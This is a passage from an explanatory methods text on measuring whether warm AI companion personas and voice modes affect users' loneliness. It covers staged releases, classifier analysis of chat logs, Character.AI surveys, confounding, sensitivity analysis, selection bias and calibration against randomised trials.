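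The order of release matters as much as the timing, because a company that starts with its most enthusiastic market has chosen a group whose loneliness may already be changing differently from that of other markets. Choosing the order by lottery turns the release into a randomised trial of access. This works best with many small regions, because if there are only two large countries, a local event in one could hide the assistant's effect. The developer would also need to start measuring loneliness several months before the first release, and avoid changing the assistant's warmth or memory in the same update.

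## What logs and surveys can and cannot show

A staged release takes months to plan, but a company already has usage logs and can survey users within days. Both cover ordinary conversations outside an experiment. However, users chose their own personas and how much to talk, so analysts have to adjust for self-selection statistically.

### Emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI published the largest study of this kind alongside the trial it ran with MIT. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, so nobody had to read them. Each classifier uses a language model to answer a specific question, such as whether the assistant has called the user "honey" or another pet name. Five broad classifiers check a conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt and dependence. If any of these returns a yes, the system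 runs narrower classifiers for cues such as a user seeking support or expressing affection.

The main analysis covered people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. It defined "power users" as people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often than a random sample of voice users did, in some cases more than twice as often. Yet among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth did so regularly, and a few people triggered a given classifier in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that would not have been visible in an average across all voice users.

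Phang and colleagues also tracked power users over three months. For most, the share of conversations with emotional cues stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant or events in people's lives had caused the rises. The falls may be regression to the mean, because people entered the power-user group on an unusually busy, and perhaps unusually emotional, day.

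Comparing personas in usage logs can mislead. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the classifiers for the assistant's messages fired more often with text than with either voice. The two comparisons don't match exactly, since the trial's voices had custom personalities, most participants had set topics, and people assigned a voice could still type. Even so, much of the gap in the logs probably reflects who chooses voice and what they use it for, rather than voice drawing out people's emotions.

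The researchers also gave both groups of voice users a short survey and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 respondents, because these respondents mostly spoke English. The conversations of those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect real differences between users.

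### A survey of Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers measured wellbeing with six statements about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging, each rated from 1 to 7.

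People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70) than other users of the same age, gender, relationship status, time on the service and intensity of use. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the intercepts and margins of error only make sense if the coefficients are in points on the seven-point scale.

Holding intensity constant is questionable because intensity may result from seeking companionship, which would make it a post-treatment variable, like minutes of use in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The researchers' measure of intensity combines daily use with statements such as "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine." In another model, they left intensity out and adjusted for how many friends and relatives each person could confide in. The difference fell to 0.22 points (0.00 to 0.44), less than half its earlier size.

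Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a news article from the researchers' university, claims more than the data support. It reports that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, but the paper's coefficients show the opposite. Use one standard deviation more intense was associated with wellbeing 0.25 points higher for someone with an average network, and about 0.36 points higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller. The paper says that the data can't establish causation and that low wellbeing may lead people to seek companionship.

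Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness in a model that included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use. But if chatbots make people lonely through compulsive use, including problematic use in the model could hide that harm.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Groups with closer bonds reported much more care, closeness and belonging, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. A survey that measured only how connected people felt would have made close bonds with an AI look much more beneficial.

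### What adjustment and matching assume

Covariate adjustment compares people who chose different personas but are alike in everything the researchers measured. Call those measured characteristics X. The key assumption is

E[Y(plain) | chose warm, X] = E[Y(plain) | chose plain, X]

This means that, among people with the same measured characteristics X, those who chose the warm persona would have been just as lonely with the plain persona as those who chose the plain one. In the first section's invented population, the selection difference was 0.50 points and the warm persona's effect on those who chose it was 0.10 points. If the measured characteristics accounted for four-fifths of the selection difference, 0.10 points of that difference would remain, and the developer would estimate an effect of 0.20 points, twice the true effect.

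Regression adjusts for differences such as age and past use with an equation for how they relate to loneliness. Matching instead pairs each user of the warm persona with a similar user of the plain one, so the analyst doesn't need to know that relationship. But both methods assume that the two groups don't differ in unmeasured ways that affect loneliness. With matching, the analyst also has to drop anyone without a match, so if the loneliest people all choose the warm persona, the result won't apply to them.

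A company's logs don't contain many of the reasons people choose a persona. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not collect its users' gender or their earlier experience with AI, and a system that stores only classifier results won't record a bereavement either. Matching users on what they write may not solve the problem. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared matched Reddit users and found that companion users' language became more grief-related after they started using a companion. Companions might cause grief, but the same change would appear if a death had led people to seek a companion.

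Researchers can check their results by including a kind of use that should have no effect. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, separates conversation and advice from uses such as programming and translation. If translating documents appeared to make people as lonely as chatting did, researchers would have good reason to suspect that the users differed in some unmeasured way.

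### How strong a hidden vulnerability would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for a trait they didn't measure, but they can work out how strong it would have to be to produce their result. This is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose that seeking companionship on Character.AI has no effect on wellbeing, and that some users have a vulnerability, such as depression, that the survey missed. Among people who are alike on the measured characteristics, the expected gap is then

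gap = (points of wellbeing that vulnerable people lose) × (share of companionship users who are vulnerable − share of other users who are)

The table shows the difference in shares that would fully explain each of the two estimates.

| Vulnerability lowers wellbeing by | Difference in shares to explain 0.22 points | Difference in shares to explain 0.48 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 44 percentage points | 96 percentage points |
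| 1.0 point | 22 | 48 |
| 1.5 points | 15 | 32 |
| 2.0 points | 11 | 24 |

If depression lowers wellbeing by 2 points on this scale, and 15% of other users are depressed, then 26% of companionship users would have to be depressed to explain the smaller estimate. That is easy to believe, since half of the scale's six statements are about feeling good, bad or lonely. To explain the larger estimate, 39% would have to be depressed, which is high but possible among people who go to a chatbot mainly for company. A mild vulnerability that lowered wellbeing by only half a point could not explain the larger estimate unless nearly all companionship users had it and hardly any other users did.

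Social network size, which the researchers measured, gives a benchmark for how much a hidden trait would have to matter. Each additional standard deviation of network size was associated with 0.49 points higher wellbeing, and the study's results imply that companionship users' networks were about 0.29 standard deviations smaller than other people's. That difference in network size corresponds to about 0.14 points of wellbeing (0.49 × 0.29). A hidden trait would therefore have to matter about 1.6 times as much as network size to explain the 0.22 points that remained after adjusting for network size, and about 3.4 times as much to explain the 0.48 points.

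Self-selection alone could plausibly explain the smaller estimate, so this survey is weak evidence that companionship use lowers wellbeing. The calculation doesn't show that such use is harmless, though. If people who seek companionship have a hidden trait that protects them, such as unusual resilience, the true harm would be larger than the estimate.

### Comparing people with themselves

With repeated measurements, researchers can compare the same person at different times, which removes every trait that stays constant, measured or not. A common model is

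loneliness this month = person's usual level + level common to everyone this month + β × (1 if using the warm persona this month, 0 if not)

Vulnerability that changes over time can still bias β, although lifelong shyness can't because it is part of a person's usual level. Suppose a woman uses the plain persona in ordinary months, when her loneliness is 2.0, and switches to the warm one in bad months, when it is 2.6. Comparing those months makes the warm persona appear to add 0.6 points to her loneliness. If she would have scored 2.7 in the bad months without it, the warm persona lowered her loneliness by 0.1 points.

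The model also assumes that past loneliness doesn't influence which persona people use now. If people switch to the warm persona after an unusually lonely month, their loneliness will tend to fall anyway, and the drop will look like an effect of the persona.

### Which came first

Cross-lagged models try to establish direction by using each variable to predict the other at the next survey:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use

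later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness

If b is positive, use predicts later loneliness even after accounting for earlier loneliness. To interpret b as the effect of use on loneliness, researchers must assume that they measured earlier loneliness accurately, that no third factor drives both use and later loneliness, and that the time between surveys suits how quickly the effect appears and fades. A harm that appeared within days and faded within weeks would not show up in surveys four months apart.

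Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that chatbot use and emotional isolation each predicted the other when isolation was measured with a single question. With a broader measure, low connection predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially.

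In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbots affect people's recent feelings more readily than their stable view of their social lives. That is reasonable, but measurement error could produce the same pattern. Suppose loneliness never changes and chatbot use has no effect on it, but the two correlate at 0.3. If 40% of the variation in answers to a single question is noise, adjusting for the earlier answer removes only part of the difference between users and non-users, so use appears to raise later loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. With a longer scale in which only 10% of the variation is noise, the apparent effect falls to 0.03, which a study could easily miss. Asking several questions about recent isolation would help separate the two explanations.

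Folk and Dunn also asked about break-ups, relocations, new relationships and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people felt less connected after a break-up but did not go on to use chatbots more. This is evidence against the scenario, used several times in earlier sections, in which a break-up leads people to turn to an assistant. It doesn't rule it out, because someone could use a chatbot for a few weeks and stop well before the next survey.

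### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They predicted wellbeing at the second survey from wellbeing at the first and use at both, adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and time on the service. They repeated this analysis for intensity of use, companionship and willingness to disclose personal matters.

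Early chatbot use did not directly predict later wellbeing. For intensity of use, the direct coefficient was −0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.51). The significant association was indirect, also −0.03 (p = 0.025). People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who did so a year later had lower wellbeing. But that later use and wellbeing were measured in the same survey. People may have been using chatbots heavily because they felt bad, so the year of follow-up is weaker evidence than it seems about whether heavy use lowers wellbeing.

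The evidence that chatbots displace human company has a similar weakness. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17 standard deviations), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. The same result could appear if people who had always spent little time with others used chatbots more intensively.

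Zhang and colleagues checked their results by replacing use at the second survey with simulated use at some point between the surveys. The association with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated figure moved closer to the first survey. They present this as evidence that their results are robust. But we would also expect the association to weaken if people's current mood affects how much they currently use chatbots, and the simulation didn't test for hidden causes of both mood and use.

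### When some people are missing

Compared with all the original participants, those who returned after a year had used chatbots less intensively, had lower wellbeing and were more often single. About 60% of the original participants had stopped using Prolific, the panel through which the researchers recruited them.

The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman. One equation estimates each person's chance of taking part, and another adjusts the outcome for it:

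expected wellbeing of a participant = prediction ignoring selection + ρ × σ × λ

Here λ is larger for people who seemed unlikely to take part, σ is the spread of the unexplained differences in wellbeing, and ρ is the correlation between those differences and the unmeasured reasons for taking part. To estimate ρ reliably, researchers need a variable that affects participation and is connected with wellbeing only through the other measured variables. The follow-up study used the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. This is a sensible choice, though people who spend long hours on online tasks may also see fewer friends.

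The correction in the earlier Character.AI survey is much weaker. In that survey, 237 participants donated chat histories, and Zhang and colleagues found that donors with a larger share of companionship conversations had lower wellbeing. Their equation for predicting who donated included only age, gender, relationship status and time on the service, which were all in the equation for wellbeing too. Because it included no variable that affected only donation, the correction depended almost entirely on the assumed statistical distribution of the unmeasured factors.

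It also left out intensity of use, disclosure and wellbeing, although all three predicted who donated conversations. The paper's text describes donors as more intense users, but its regression shows they were less intense. People with lower wellbeing were more likely to donate, so the finding that 80.3% of donated conversations involved emotional or social support may overstate how common such conversations are. Donors could also choose which conversations to share.

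A developer could improve on this by randomly offering some people $20 to donate and others $40. The larger payment should attract more donors, and because the amount is assigned at random, it would be unrelated to wellbeing measured beforehand.

Survey non-response can also make personas appear to differ in how common distress is among their users. In this invented example, each persona has 1,000 users, and distress is equally common in both groups.

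| | Warm persona | Plain persona |
|---|---|---|
| Users in distress | 100 | 100 |
| Distressed users who answer | 20% | 5% |
| Other users who answer | 10% | 10% |
| Distressed users among those who answer | 20 of 110 (18%) | 5 of 95 (5%) |

Distressed users of the warm persona might answer a survey because they feel attached to the persona, while distressed users of the plain one ignore the survey. The warm persona's users would then appear more than three times as likely to be in distress. OpenAI's survey reached people through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and Phang and colleagues warn that those who answered may not be typical. A company can partly check for this bias by comparing classifier results for people who answered and people who didn't.

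People who leave a product don't appear in later surveys of its users. Suppose 100 people try a voice, 30 of them become 0.50 points lonelier and go back to text, and the other 70 don't change. The voice has raised loneliness by an average of 0.15 points across the 100, but a survey of current voice users would show no harm. The 30 who left would also make text users look lonelier. Both Character.AI studies recruited only people who had used the service for more than a month, and about half had used it for more than a year, so people who tried it briefly and felt worse are missing.

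### Emulating a trial from logs

When people drop out or the order of events is unclear, epidemiologists specify the trial they would like to run and imitate it with existing records. To study an assistant's voice, a developer could start with everyone who has used the assistant in text for a month and has never tried the voice. Each Monday, the developer would compare the people who try it that week with those who don't, adjusting only for information recorded before that Monday. Both groups would receive questionnaires for three months. Anyone who stopped using the voice after two days would stay in the voice group, as in an intention-to-treat comparison, and people who hadn't tried it yet could enter the comparison again the following week.

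This method keeps the 30 unhappy people in the analysis and stops the developer from accidentally adjusting for something the voice has changed. But the developer still can't tell from it why one person tried the voice that Monday and another didn't. If loneliness prompted the decision and doesn't show up in the earlier records, the emulated trial has the same selection problem as an ordinary comparison.

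### When a classifier reacts to the persona

An automated classifier may detect the assistant's manner instead of the user's state. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the engaging voice triggered the classifiers for the assistant's messages more often than the neutral voice did, but the classifiers for users' messages did not show the same pattern. Combining both kinds of classifier into a single score could have led researchers to mistake affectionate language from the assistant for affection from the user.

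A classifier that flags distress in chat logs can find a difference between personas where none exists. Suppose 5% of users are in distress whether the assistant is plain or warm, and the classifier catches 80% of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the other users of the plain assistant but 3% of the other users of the warm one, because phrases such as "I'm here for you" make an ordinary complaint look like a crisis. It will then flag 4.95% of the plain assistant's users and 6.85% of the warm one's, so distress will appear 38% more common with the warm assistant.

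Hiding the assistant's replies from the classifier prevents their tone from affecting its results, but short user messages can be hard to interpret without them. A developer can also rewrite only the assistant's replies in a set of real conversations to make them warmer, then run the classifier on both versions. The users' words are identical, so any difference in the results comes from the classifier. Users may also pick up a warm assistant's vocabulary and describe a bad day in more emotional terms than they otherwise would, which this test can't detect.

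Conversation length can also distort a classifier's results. Phang and colleagues counted a cue as present in a trial conversation if any single message triggered the classifier, and they acknowledge that this makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% per message, a conversation of 10 messages has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, and one of 60 messages has a 26% chance. If a warm persona keeps people talking longer, the extra messages alone will make it seem to cause distress.

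### Why logs are still worth analysing

Logs can cover enough users to detect changes that a trial of 1,000 people would be too small to detect. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week. If that rate rose by a tenth after an update, to 0.165%, a developer would need data on about 1.1 million users before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Recruiting that many people for a trial is impractical, but ChatGPT already had more than 400 million weekly users when Phang and colleagues wrote their paper.

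Logs also include people who talk to an assistant for hours every evening, who would be scarce in a trial that paid for five minutes a day. Logs can provide a warning within days of a release, before a questionnaire about the past month would show anything. A sudden rise in messages about self-harm is a good reason to pause a release and investigate, and it would be irresponsible to wait for a trial to show whether the update caused it.

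Time spent using an AI assistant is probably a poor warning sign by itself. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit of giving up AI depended on how long people had had their accounts, not on how much they used AI each day. A monitoring system that flagged only the heaviest users might therefore have missed many of the people who benefited most. But minutes recorded in logs might be more informative than the participants' own estimates.

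### Calibrating the analysis against a trial

The best way to judge how far to trust a log analysis is to test it on a question that a trial has already answered. The MIT and OpenAI project allows a rough version of this test. In the logs, voice conversations contained far more emotional cues than text conversations, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness or the other outcomes. But the logs and the trial covered different people and measured different things, so we can't use the comparison to work out how large the log analysis's error was.

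A developer can do better by releasing a voice to a random half of users and sending questionnaires to everyone. As the section on encouragement explained, comparing the two halves gives the voice's effect on the people who choose it. The developer can then look only at the half with access and compare people who chose the voice with people who didn't, using the log analysis's usual adjustments. Both methods estimate the same effect on the same people. If the trial gives 0.10 points and the adjusted comparison gives 0.22, the 0.12-point difference is, apart from random error, selection bias that the adjustments didn't remove.

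Even without a trial, the developer can run the adjusted comparison on loneliness measured before anyone could use the voice, as long as it doesn't adjust for those scores. The voice can't have affected loneliness before it existed, so any apparent effect must come from selection or chance. Finding no apparent effect is only mildly reassuring, because this test can't detect a crisis that begins just as someone starts using the voice.

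In the Microsoft study described in the first section, the same adjustments matched the randomised result for one outcome but not for another, so a developer should repeat the calibration for each outcome and for several features. If the errors typically fall between 0.05 and 0.15 points, an adjusted gap of 0.10 for a new persona is very weak evidence of an effect, but a gap of 0.50 would justify starting a trial immediately.
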